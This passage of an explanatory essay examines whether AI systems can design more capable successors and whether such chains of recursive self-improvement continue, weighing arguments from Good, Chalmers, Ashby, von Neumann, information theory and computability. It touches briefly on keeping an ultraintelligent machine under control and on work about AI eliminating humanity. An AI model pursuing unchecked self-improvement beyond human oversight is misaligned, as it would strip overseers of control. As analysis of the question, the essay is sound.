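# Can a Designer Build a Mind More Capable Than Its Own, and Can Its Successors Keep Doing So?

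## The two questions and the terms they need

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an artificial intelligence (AI) could help to design a more capable AI, which could then help to design a better one still, and so on. The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the idea its best-known form and called the result an "intelligence explosion". For decades most of the discussion took place outside universities, on internet forums and in popular books. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought it a shame that academics had neglected the idea. It has since become a commercial goal. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, names four young companies working in the area and adds that the large AI companies are thinking seriously about it too.

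The first question is whether a designer can build a system more capable than itself. The second is whether a line of systems, each designing the next, can keep becoming more capable until it reaches physical limits.

"Designer" here means whatever produces a system, whether a person, a team, a machine, or people and machines together. A successor is a system that its designer intends to be more capable than the systems before it. The first step happens when a designer produces something more capable than itself. A chain is a sequence of systems in which each designs the next.

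### Why the answers can differ

For simplicity, we assume that one number measures how capable a system is. Chalmers makes the same assumption, but grants that somebody might deny that any single property deserves to be called intelligence. Let x be a designer's capability, and let D(x), its design capacity, be the capability of the best system it could produce. The first question is whether D(x) is greater than x for the designers who exist now. The second is whether D(x) stays greater than x as x increases.

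Some invented numbers show how the answer to the first question can be yes and the answer to the second no. Suppose the best human engineers have a capability of 100 and the best machine they can build has 130. That machine might build one at 140, which might build one at 143, which might be unable to build anything above 143. The chain would then stop even though no physical limit had been reached. Capability can also stay bounded if the chain never stops. If the first gain is 30 points and each later gain is half the one before, every generation is more capable than the last, but none ever reaches 160.

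The reverse combination is possible too, and Good himself described it. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case he looked to specially bred men and women for rapid progress in science. He then added that the ceiling might hold only until those bred geniuses attacked the problem. In that story people as they are now cannot take the first step, but a somewhat more capable designer could, and a chain might follow. (Good thought it odds-on that no ceiling exists.)

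Both questions are about capacity. A war, a ban or lack of interest could end a chain of successors that was otherwise able to continue. Chalmers calls such things "defeaters" and sets them aside.

### Good's argument, step by step

In his 1965 monograph Good gave the core of the argument a single paragraph. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
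2. People can build such a machine.
3. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
4. So the ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person does, and could design machines better than itself.
5. Those machines could do the same in turn, the intelligence explosion follows, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

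Steps 1 and 2 belong to the first question. Step 4 moves to the second, because there the machine becomes the designer. Steps 1 and 3 imply only that the machine is a better designer than people are, so it could produce something better than the best that people could produce. To conclude that it could produce something better than itself, one has to add that people designed the machine, a premise Chalmers supplies in his reconstruction. Steps 4 and 5 also don't specify how much better each machine is. A chain of machines in which each gain is half the previous one would satisfy every line up to the word "explosion", which Good thought would follow "unquestionably".

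Most of the monograph is about step 2: how an artificial network of neurons might store meanings, recall them and handle language. He offered little more than a guess about the cost of going from a machine with ordinary human intelligence to an ultraintelligent one. If anyone could build the first, he thought it fairly probable that they could build the second for twice the cost. His 1962 essay describes a similar progression, starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would cost many times as much, and one at the level of the baby Newton only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

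Both guesses rest on the idea that the difference between an ordinary mind and a brilliant one is small in engineering terms. Good considered one reason to doubt this, which was that a brain above a certain size might run into insuperable problems of organisation, as firms and countries can. That would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. He preferred more mundane explanations, for example that a bigger head would make a person top-heavy.

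His dates were wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he called an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. These errors count against his judgment of how hard step 2 would be, but they don't affect steps 3 to 5.

### Three ways to surpass a designer

A system can be "more capable than its designer" in at least three senses, and much confusion comes from using evidence for one sense in arguments about another.

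The simplest way for a mind to be more capable is to do the same thinking faster, or in more copies. Chalmers stipulates that a gain in speed with no other relevant change is not a gain in intelligence, and he distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers notes that physics rules out the infinite version. Still, a speed explosion doesn't require any designer to have a better idea than its predecessor could have had, while an intelligence explosion could in principle happen with no change in speed.

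Copies work much as speed does. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies three yearly trends (1.5 times more computing per dollar, 2.5 times more spending, and algorithms 3 times more efficient) and rounds the product down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". If that growth lasted ten years, ten billion copies of an AI system could run for every one that can run today, which is more copies than there are people. Genewein and colleagues stress how uncertain each factor is, and the calculation does not show whether any one copy has become cleverer.

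A system can also surpass its designer at one task without being more intelligent than the designer. Good mentioned early programs that proved elementary theorems and sometimes found better proofs than their programmers would have thought of. In his example, a program proved that a triangle AOB with equal sides OA and OB also has equal angles at A and B. It did this by showing that AOB is congruent to BOA, the same triangle with its vertices listed in reverse order.

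The third sense is being more capable across most tasks, which is what Good's definition requires. This sense still depends on whom the system is compared with. Chalmers measures AI+ against the most intelligent human, and defines AI++ as a system as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Genewein and colleagues set the bar for superintelligence at large organisations of people. The difference is considerable when the designer is itself an organisation, because a system could be more capable than each employee of a laboratory and still be less capable than the laboratory as a whole.

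The three senses overlap. Many copies that exchange information quickly enough may amount to one larger mind, and Good remarked that with tight enough communication, whether there was one machine or several would be a matter of definition. A chain also doesn't strictly need broad superiority. The one task that keeps it going is designing AI systems, and Good used his broad definition only to make sure that this task was included. The task may not be narrow, though, since it involves mathematics, programming, experiment and judging results.

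Chess is a good test of which sense applies. In his 1952 essay *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?*, the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby distinguished between a machine that beats its designer by brute calculation, working through more continuations than he has time for, and one that outplays him because it judges positions better. Only the second really exceeds its designer. Good similarly worried that a machine might occasionally beat a grandmaster with a memorized opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which gives 1,440 starting positions and makes memorizing openings nearly useless.

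The line is not perfectly sharp. Good also observed that much of what passes for imagination in chess can become routine, and that ideas which take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master. So a machine that calculates enough may appear to have judgment. One way to decide is to ask whether the designer would find the same moves if he had unlimited time but only his own way of thinking about the game. If he would, the machine was only faster.

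### Writing out behaviour, or setting up a process that finds it

A designer could hardly build a machine with better judgment than his own if he first had to write that judgment down. A program for noughts and crosses, for example, can be a table that lists the right reply to every position, and such a table contains only what its author entered. In Good's day, people often made the general claim that a computer does only what someone has programmed it to do.

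But a designer can also specify a test for good results and a procedure that searches for results that pass it. In search, a program generates candidate answers and keeps those that pass. Artificial evolution is search with inheritance. The program keeps the best candidates, makes altered copies of them, tests the copies and repeats. In both cases the designer knows what counts as success but not which answer will succeed.

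Ashby built a small physical example, the Homeostat, and described it in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956). It had four boxes of electrical components that acted on one another. Each box had a needle, and the machine had to keep all four needles steady at the centre. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of internal settings from a table of random numbers, and a mechanism that kept changing the settings until the needles settled. He did not work out which settings would succeed, and had not foreseen in detail the combinations that did.

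Training a neural network is the most important version of this today. A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start out random. The training program feeds the network an example, compares its output with the desired output, and expresses the error as a single number. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, shifts each weight a little in that direction, and repeats the process with more examples. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the fragment that comes next. Later training strengthens whatever produces answers that people or automatic checks mark as good.

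Good expected something like this. He proposed artificial synapses whose strength would have a small chance of increasing by a step after successful use, and of decreasing by a step after long disuse. Modern training calculates which way to adjust each weight instead of relying on chance, but the division of labour is the same. The designers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, and training sets the weights. Good expected reinforcement to produce decisions whose logic the machine's designers did not fully understand, and he suggested that people would tend to describe such decisions as the machine's "judgement".

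### What counts as a generation

In present practice, a generation is usually one round in which a laboratory, made up of people, AI systems, automatic tests and a great deal of computing hardware, produces its next model, which then becomes one of the laboratory's tools for the following round. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly describe recursive improvement as something a distributed research arrangement can do without any one AI rewriting itself. Popular accounts often picture a single program that rewrites its own code instead. Good allowed for something close to that when he answered the objection that a machine might refuse to design its own replacement. He replied that it could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

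A chain therefore requires only that the laboratory can build a better next model with the new model than it could with the old one. The new model does not have to be more capable than the laboratory that made it.

The machines' share of the work also varies. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites a scale from the AI company Anthropic. The scale starts with people writing all the code, as they did before 2023, and moves through coding assistants to agents that hand work to other agents, where Anthropic places the present. It ends with agents that design and train their own successors. Conitzer tried a small version of that last stage. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train the largest language model it could in its working environment, and it did the whole job from one prompt. The resulting model was far weaker than the system that made it, as expected with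 so little computing power. A machine can therefore already produce another machine from start to finish, but producing a better one is a separate achievement.

Authors disagree about how much of this counts as recursive self-improvement. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies the term only when an AI system takes part in modifying itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised version in later work and later improvement. This excludes a chatbot that only revises its own answer, because the system itself stays the same. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which the weak form makes a system perform better within a fixed method and the strong form improves its ability to improve. According to that paper, no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong form.

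Recursive self-improvement is best defined broadly here, as a process in which gains in AI's ability are used to produce further gains, with or without people in the loop. Conitzer notes that AI already speeds up the making of the next model while people still do some of the steps. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that separate evidence is needed to show that this help is strong enough for the gains to compound. Showing that the loop could run with little human direction would take still more evidence.

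### Four positions

Two of the main positions concern the first step and two concern the chain. One is that a machine cannot exceed its designer, because whatever it does follows from what the designer put into it. Ashby and others reply that it can, because a designer can set up a process of search, selection or learning that chooses better than the designer would. Good and Chalmers hold that each generation can build a better one, so a chain, once begun, would carry intelligence far beyond the human level. Others hold that the gains shrink from one generation to the next, so a chain may begin but level off long before it reaches physical limits.

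## The view that a machine cannot exceed its designer

Long before computers existed, philosophers held that a maker must be greater than what it makes, and applied this idea to God and the world. Its more recent defenders rely on undisputed theorems about computation, so most of the disagreement is about whether those theorems bear on intelligence.

### Causes and craftsmen

The French philosopher René Descartes held in *Meditations* (1641) that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, because otherwise part of the effect would have come from nothing. He inferred that the more perfect cannot come from the less perfect, and he used this principle to argue that God exists. He found in himself the idea of an infinite and supremely intelligent being, and concluded that only such a being could have put it there, since he himself was finite. He also denied that his parents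 had made him as a thinking thing. He thought they had only prepared the matter that his mind occupied, and that whatever produced his mind had to be a thinking thing too.

Descartes's own version of the principle doesn't rule out a designer building a machine more intelligent than itself, as applying the principle to amounts of intelligence would. His version concerns very broad grades of reality, in which a property has less reality than a thing and a finite thing has less than an infinite one. A mind somewhat cleverer than Descartes's would still be a finite thinking thing, and so of the same grade. He even allowed that his own knowledge might keep growing, and denied only that it could ever become actually infinite. His principle also concerns the *total* cause. For a modern neural network, that includes the text it was trained on, which millions of people wrote, so even a strict reading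 wouldn't set the limit at the designer's mind.

The argument from design, which reasons from the order in nature to an intelligent creator, also depends on inferring a finer maker from a fine product. David Hume attacked this argument in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). His character Philo imagines someone who admires a ship, forms a high opinion of the carpenter, and then finds him to be "a stupid mechanic" who copied an art that others had improved over many ages. By copying their work, the carpenter built a better ship than he could have thought of himself.

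Charles Darwin's theory explained design without any need for thinking. In *Darwin's “strange inversion of reasoning”*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2009) quotes a critic from 1868 who complained that, on this theory, one can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett considers that a fair summary of what Darwin discovered. If natural selection produced human minds, then a process with no intelligence produced intelligence, and the causal principle is false for intelligence. Anyone who defends the principle for intelligence must therefore deny that natural selection produced human minds, and at least one recent defender does.

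### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

In 1843, Ada Lovelace made the best-known version of the claim about computers when she wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine has no pretensions to originate anything and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

The claim that a computer does only what it is told is true of every computer, including one that beats its programmer at chess, if it means that the computer carries out its instructions. The much stronger claim that the programmer must already know what those instructions will lead to is false for most interesting programs.

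In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replied to a variant of the stronger claim, that a machine can never take people by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he hadn't calculated carefully enough what to expect. He thought the objection rested on a mistaken assumption that philosophers and mathematicians are especially prone to make, that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, but nobody knows whether White can force a win. Turing also doubted that people meet the objection's standard, since a person's original work may have grown from what they were taught.

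Surprise alone proves little, because a broken machine can also be surprising. Turing's more important reply was a proposal to build a "child machine" and educate it. He expected its teacher to know little about what was going on inside it, so the teacher would not be ordering each step. He had no proof that this would work, and he described some of his supporting remarks as "recitations tending to produce belief".

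Lovelace's claim has a modern counterpart about programs that search. In the Mind Matters podcast interview *Dr. Winston Ewert* (2025), Ewert, a programmer, argues that computer simulations of evolution succeed because their authors build the result in. His clearest example is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that evolves the phrase "Methinks it is like a weasel" from random letters. The program favours strings that are closer to that phrase, which Dawkins had stored in it. Ewert is right about this program, which could never produce a phrase that Dawkins hadn't already written. But many searches have no stored answer to compare with. The theorem prover that Good described checked whether each step followed from earlier ones, which it could do even if its authors had never seen the proof.

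### Machines that make simpler machines

Ordinary manufacturing also seems to support the view. A lathe is more complicated than the shafts and screws it makes, and a car factory is far more complicated than a car. The mathematician John von Neumann considered this pattern in a 1948 lecture, published in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He reasoned that a machine that builds another must somehow contain a full description of it, as well as the equipment to turn that description into a product. One would therefore expect each machine to be less complicated than the one that built it. Yet animals and plants produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become more complicated.

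Von Neumann showed how a machine could do the same. Suppose it has a plentiful supply of simple standard parts:

1. A constructor, A, reads a coded description of any machine and builds that machine out of the parts.
2. A copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
3. A controller, C, makes A build the machine in the description, makes B copy the description, puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it.
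4. If A, B and C together carry a description of A + B + C, they build another A + B + C with its own copy of the description. The machine has reproduced.
5. If they instead carry a description of A + B + C + F, where F is some extra part, they build A + B + C + F. The offspring has a part that its parent lacked, and it can pass that part on.

The design depends on using the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on forever. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in both ways.

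This refutes the claim that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. Von Neumann thought that the claim holds below some minimum level of complication, and that above it a machine can reproduce itself or build something more complicated. But complication here means how many parts a machine has and how they fit together, not intelligence. F could be a better reasoning unit or scrap metal. The construction explains how a machine can build an improvement, but not how anyone comes up with one. Someone had to write the description of F, which the parent carried from the start. The offspring will build more machines with F but add nothing further unless something, such as a random copying error, alters the description.

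### How much information a program can add

If the parent's description of F counts as part of the parent, the parent's offspring contains nothing new. Information theory makes this observation a theorem, which is probably the most persuasive argument for the view.

It uses a measure that Ray Solomonoff and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov developed independently in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A string of a million zeros and the first million digits of pi both have very low complexity, because short programs can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, since any program that prints them is likely to be about as long as the list of results.

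Now suppose that a program P, with a length of |P| bits, takes no input and prints x. Then P is one of the programs that print x, and the shortest such program can't be longer than P. If P is in a different programming language from the one we use to measure complexity, we can put an interpreter of fixed length c in front of it. So

K(x) ≤ |P| + c,

where c doesn't depend on x or P. Since x may itself be a program, the bound also covers design. A program that works without any input can't print a successor whose complexity exceeds its own length by more than a constant.

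It might seem that a chain could escape this by adding a little at every generation. It can add only a very little. Let P₁ print P₂, let P₂ print P₃, and so on, all without input. To obtain the nth program we need only P₁, the number n, and a short loop that runs each program in turn and stops at the nth. The loop has a fixed length. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, plus a smaller amount to mark where the number ends. Therefore

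K(Pₙ) ≤ |P₁| + log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + c′,

where c′ is another constant. After a million generations the terms that depend on n come to about 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary text.

Matt Mahoney (2010), a computer scientist who works on data compression, applied this reasoning to self-improvement in *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs*. In his model, a goal is a function that gives every output a score, and a program has that goal if its score keeps rising without limit as it runs longer. Program Q improves on program P if both have the goal, Q scores higher than P at some time, and P never scores higher than Q after that. A program is recursively self-improving if it can print a successor that improves on it, which can do the same, and so on forever.

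Such programs exist, and they can be trivial. If the goal is to print large numbers, a program could print the number of steps it has run multiplied by a stored number k and, when asked for a successor, print a copy of itself with k increased by one. Each version meets the definition of an improvement on the last. Mahoney concludes that the complexity of the nth program in an improving chain can grow only about as fast as log n, so a closed chain acquires new knowledge extremely slowly.

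This is decisive for some kinds of knowledge. A program can't work out the contents of a letter it has never received, however many generations it goes through. But K(x) measures how much information it takes to specify x, which is a poor guide to what x can do. A long string of coin tosses, for example, has nearly the highest complexity possible for its length but can't do anything.

Chess shows that a very simple program can be more capable than a much more complex one. A program can list every legal move in a position, every reply to each move, and so on until each line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It can then work backwards from the ends to label every earlier position and choose a move that secures the best result. This program plays perfectly, and its complexity is tiny because it needs only a few pages of code. The neural networks in today's best chess programs take up many megabytes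 and still don't play perfectly.

The short program would take far too long to run. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible chess games. A computer that examined a billion billion of them every second would need about 10¹⁰² seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Better programs can skip much of this work, but nobody knows how to skip nearly enough to finish in a practical time. A program that plays well in the time available needs something the short program lacks, such as a good way to judge positions without following them to the end. That addition might follow logically from the rules, and so hardly change K, yet it would turn a useless player into a strong one.

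On a smaller scale, programmers have already done this. They have run a backwards search over every chess position with seven or fewer pieces and stored the results in tables. Short programs produced many terabytes of these tables, which let a computer play such endings instantly and without mistakes. Some of the wins take more than 500 moves, far beyond what any grandmaster could work out. The tables stay within the Kolmogorov bound because the same short code can produce them again.

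The argument from information leaves out how much computing an observer can do. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), by Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues, proposes a measure that includes it. The measure is defined for a given set of data and an observer with a fixed limit on computing time. Among the models the observer could run within that limit, it uses the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. This total includes the length of the model and the length of whatever the model fails to predict. The length of the model is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that this observer could learn. The length of the unpredictable remainder is the data's entropy for that observer.

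Two examples show how epiplexity differs from Kolmogorov complexity. A cryptographic random-number generator expands a short secret key into billions of digits. The digits have low Kolmogorov complexity because the key and the generator are enough to reproduce them. But they look like noise to an observer who can't break the code, so for that observer their entropy is high and their epiplexity is close to zero. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer too slow to simulate every cell can still predict a good deal by learning which patterns stay put, which travel across the grid and what happens when they collide. A description of this structure can be much longer than the rules.

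Finzi, Qiu and colleagues conclude that computation can create information for a limited observer, and that a model can learn a program more complex than the one that generated its data. This removes the apparent paradox of a closed system learning something by thinking. It doesn't show that a chain of designers would learn anything useful, because epiplexity, their measure of structure, counts structure whether or not it helps with design. A closed system also still can't learn facts about the world that don't follow from what it already has, which is part of what limits training without outside data.

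### What no computer can compute

Another argument concerns which problems computers can solve. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer, and as far as anyone knows it can compute anything that a real computer could, given enough time and memory. But there are some well-defined problems it cannot solve. The most famous is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

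If a program H always solved the halting problem correctly, we could write a second program that runs H on its own code, then loops forever if H predicts that it will halt and halts if H predicts that it will loop. H would be wrong about this program either way, so no such H exists.

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, uses results of this kind to argue that an intelligence explosion is mathematically impossible. In Mind Matters' *What AI Machines Won't Be Able to Achieve*, he says that a machine at one level of computing power cannot create a machine at a higher level. For instance, a Turing machine can't write a program that solves the halting problem. If it could, a single Turing machine could write that program and then run it, and so solve the halting problem itself, which no Turing machine can do. Bringsjord holds that successive machines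 could gain only speed, and that speed isn't intelligence, just as Aristotle's logic is no less impressive for the long time it may have taken him.

Chalmers replies that systems in the same computational class can differ enormously in intelligence. If people are Turing-level systems, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein are all in the same class, and Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any person is near the top of it. A mouse's brain running a million times faster would not discover relativity, so the difference is not one of speed either. Successors could in principle exceed people in the same way, without being faster or belonging to a higher class.

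This reply is decisive, because an intelligence explosion needs only room within the class, and the argument from computability puts no limit on that.

Chalmers adds that the theorem covers only machines limited to their own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contained a process that no Turing machine could compute, an AI able to handle physical materials might build a device that uses it. Bringsjord also believes that people are above the Turing level and that AI must stay at or below it. Chalmers finds little reason to believe either claim. If human brains did use some non-computable process, engineers might be able to use it too.

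Chatbots now routinely do tasks that Bringsjord gave as examples of what no machine could do. They write coherent 500-word stories from a one-sentence prompt. They also work out how many more apples two boys with three and five apples would need to reach the seventh prime number, and explain why. (The answer is nine.) This doesn't affect his theorem, but it does count against his judgment of which tasks computers can't do.

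### Ewert's argument from the halting problem

Ewert accepts that human problem-solving is computation, and tries to show that a designer is limited even within the Turing class. He begins by turning questions into halting problems. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can check each of these numbers in turn and stop if it finds an exception, so the conjecture is true if and only if the program never halts. Ewert thinks any cognitive problem can take this form, so he describes a mind as a "partial halting detector", which can determine whether some programs halt but not others.

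Ewert applies his argument to design in *Why AI and Darwinian Theory Share the Same Computational Limits*, the continuation of his podcast interview with Intelligent Design the Future. He argues that building a better detector requires knowing that its additional answers are correct, and that anyone who can already judge those answers is already that intelligent. Since no detector can correctly predict its own behaviour in every case, he concludes that a detector can verify only detectors less sophisticated than itself. Ewert (2024), in *Programmer*, an excerpt from his chapter in a 2023 book, infers that AI will never match people and that no AI will build one slightly more intelligent than itself.

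He regards the halting theorem as settled and his conclusion about designers as novel, according to Mind Matters' *AGI, the Halting Problem and the Human Mind* (2025). The physicist Roger Penrose used related reasoning to conclude that the human mind isn't computational.

The contrary program shows why the new step fails. Let H be a detector that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know". Let C be a program that runs H on C, halts if H returns "runs forever", and loops forever otherwise. Since H is never wrong, it must return "don't know", and C therefore runs forever. A new detector that returns "runs forever" for C and otherwise agrees with H is also never wrong, and it settles one more case than H does. A short program can carry out this construction for any H, then repeat it for each new detector.

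Each step settles only one contrived case, so this doesn't show a route to superintelligence. But Ewert claims that an algorithm can't construct a more powerful detector at all, and here a simple algorithm does. He grants that one can always extend a detector by adding a pattern, but he requires the designer to know that the addition is correct. That requirement is too strong. H can't prove that it is never wrong, but if it is never wrong, its successor is never wrong either.

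People can also verify a method without being able to carry it out themselves. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly two thousand arrangements, far too many to check by hand. In Ewert's terms, they settled a halting question with a program whose individual results they couldn't realistically have worked out themselves. The halting theorem doesn't settle how well a designer can judge a successor better than itself, which remains a hard question.

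Ewert's argument also requires that detectors form a single ranking, and they don't. Two detectors may each settle cases that the other can't. For example, a chess program can settle positions that its author can't, while the author can settle many other questions that the program can't. Ewert expects AI to come ever closer to human ability without reaching it, and he counts the progress since ChatGPT as evidence for this. But people who think that machines will overtake their designers also expected that progress, so it doesn't favour his view over theirs.

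Ewert's conclusion about human origins resembles Descartes's. If an intelligence can come only from a greater one, natural selection can't have produced the human mind. A more intelligent source must have produced it, and that source would need a more intelligent source in turn. Ewert ends the regress with an intelligence that isn't computational. He welcomes this result because he advocates intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of deliberate design. Anyone who accepts that human minds evolved has good reason to reject the premise.

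### Knowing one's own mind

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander raised a more practical objection. As Chalmers summarises it, designing a system with greater than human intelligence would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of human thought, and people are nowhere near having either.

This view is plausible if the designer has to write out the successor's thinking rule by rule. But Chalmers replies that there are other methods, such as copying a brain's physical structure in a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Engineers could do this without a theory of how the structure produces thought. The theory might come later, since the copy would be much easier to experiment on than a living brain. However, such a copy would reach only the human level, and going further would require something more.

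Chalmers's other examples, artificial evolution and machine learning, don't have to imitate human thought. Engineers can build a system that reasons differently from people without a complete account of how people reason, just as they built aeroplanes without a complete account of how birds fly. The engineers who train neural networks can't explain what most of the weights do, yet some of the resulting systems play chess and Go far better than the people who built them.

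## The view that it can, by search, selection and learning

A designer who can't write down a good answer may still be able to recognise one. Ashby based his case on that difference. In 1952 he argued that a machine could outplay its designer at chess, and in 1956 he claimed that people of average ability could build machines to solve problems beyond any human intellect.

### Answers as selections

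Ashby started from intelligence tests, which found few people scoring above 150 and nobody above 200. He thought hoping for a genius to solve society's problems was as misguided as a Roman engineer's plan to breed stronger slaves. People gained physical power by learning to use sources outside their bodies. A workman in the 1950s could direct a thousand horsepower with muscles that supplied about a tenth of one, and Ashby wanted a device that would do the same for thinking.

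Ashby then asked where answers come from. The equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 takes 13 symbols. If each symbol could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³ possible strings, or about 2⁷³, so about 73 binary digits are enough to pick out this one. Ashby calculated that if each left or right turn that an air molecule makes after a collision is read as a binary digit, the molecules in one cubic centimetre of air produce the equation's sequence more than a hundred thousand times a second.

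The air is not a mathematician, because it spells out false equations as readily as true ones. A doodling child might also write cos²x + sin²x = 1 by accident, along with cos²x + sin²x = 2 and many other variations. As the child learns mathematics, the variations stop. Ashby argues that the child has become less productive and more selective. New ideas are easy to produce, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube can supply any number of them, and a genius is distinguished by the ability to throw out the bad ones.

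On this view, solving a problem means selecting an acceptable answer from the possible ones. Choosing one of N equally likely options is a selection of log₂ N bits, so picking out the equation is a 73-bit selection. This describes what a solver achieves but not how. No mathematician runs through 2⁷³ strings, and a machine that did would be useless.

The description is still enough to answer one version of the claim that a machine can't exceed its designer, which is that the machine can only consider candidates its designer has already thought of. A random source can supply candidates that nobody has thought of, so the only remaining difficulty is selecting among them.

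### How a small choice can control a large one

Ashby expected critics to reply that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. He compared them to medieval engineers, who knew about levers and pulleys and could have argued that no machine will ever amplify a man's power, because it can't give out more work than he puts in. Yet one man shovelling coal can keep a whole factory running. He uses a little of his own energy to lift the coal into the furnace, and the burning coal releases far more energy, which turns the wheels. Energy is conserved in both the lifting and the burning, but the amounts involved can be very different.

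Selection can work the same way. A gardener chooses one sieve from a few, and the sieve then separates thousands of stones from the soil. Likewise, the directors of a firm appoint a personnel manager, who selects the rest of the staff.

Ashby quantifies this with a telephone example in which he needs a plumber and knows only two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection of one bit. That choice leads his secretary to find Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits.

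But the example also shows that the extra bits need a source. The secretary can find the number only because somebody has already printed it next to Green's name. Without the directory, which is the equivalent of the coal, she would have to dial numbers at random and ask whoever answered. Likewise, a machine that exceeds its designer needs its own source of information about which answers are right.

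Ashby's proposed machine gets this information by testing, as the Homeostat did. Applied to a social problem, it would work as follows:

1. The designer states a condition that a solution must meet. Ashby's example was an economy with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family.
2. The designer builds a tester that comes to rest only when the condition holds, and connects it to the system that has the problem.
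3. While the condition fails, the tester lets random changes through to the system.
4. When the condition holds, the tester blocks further changes, and the system stays as it is.

Ashby proved that if such a machine settles down permanently, it has settled on a state that meets the condition. The proof is short, because the tester would have disturbed any other state. (Anyone living in the economy in question would probably prefer that the machine did its trials on a model.)

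### Where the information comes from

Ashby also put his case to the Macy conferences, meetings in New York where mathematicians, engineers, biologists and social scientists discussed control and communication in machines and living things. Two engineers, Julian Bigelow and Jerome Wiesner, objected that randomness adds no information. If the designer didn't know enough to play well, they thought, adding a source of noise to the machine could hardly make up for what the designer didn't know.

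They were right about the noise, since a string of coin tosses is no more likely to favour good chess moves than bad ones. But Ashby's machine also gets information about which moves are good from the results of its trials.

Suppose exactly one of a million candidates is right, and a test returns only "accept" or "reject". Finding the right one takes about 20 bits of information. Rejecting the first candidate gives less than two millionths of a bit, because it was almost certainly wrong anyway. Accepting it would give all 20 bits, but reaching the right candidate takes half a million trials on average. The tester supplies this information whether or not the designer could have guessed the answer, and the random source determines only the order of the trials.

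For a chess machine, the tester is the game itself. Each win, draw or loss gives at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, so a thousand results give at most about 1,600 bits. The machine learns slowly this way, but none of those bits had to come from the designer. In a 1981 collection of Ashby's papers edited by Roger Conant, the introduction to the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius* draws the same conclusion about the 1952 essay, that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information.

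This answers Bigelow and Wiesner when the machine plays outside opponents, who know things the designer doesn't. When a machine plays only against itself, the results follow from the rules and the random choices, so the Kolmogorov bound still applies. The machine then learns only consequences of the rules that nobody had worked out.

### How long the search takes

Half a million trials may be acceptable for a computer, but most interesting problems have far more than a million candidates. Ashby spent half of his 1956 paper on this difficulty. In his main example, a solution has 1,000 components, each of which can take any of 100 values, so there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, combinations. If the only possible test is to try a complete combination, trying them all at one per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years. A machine that made a million trials every microsecond would still need about 3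 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years.

Now suppose each component can be tested separately. With 100 trials for each of the 1,000 components, the search takes 100,000 trials, or a little under 28 hours at one trial a second.

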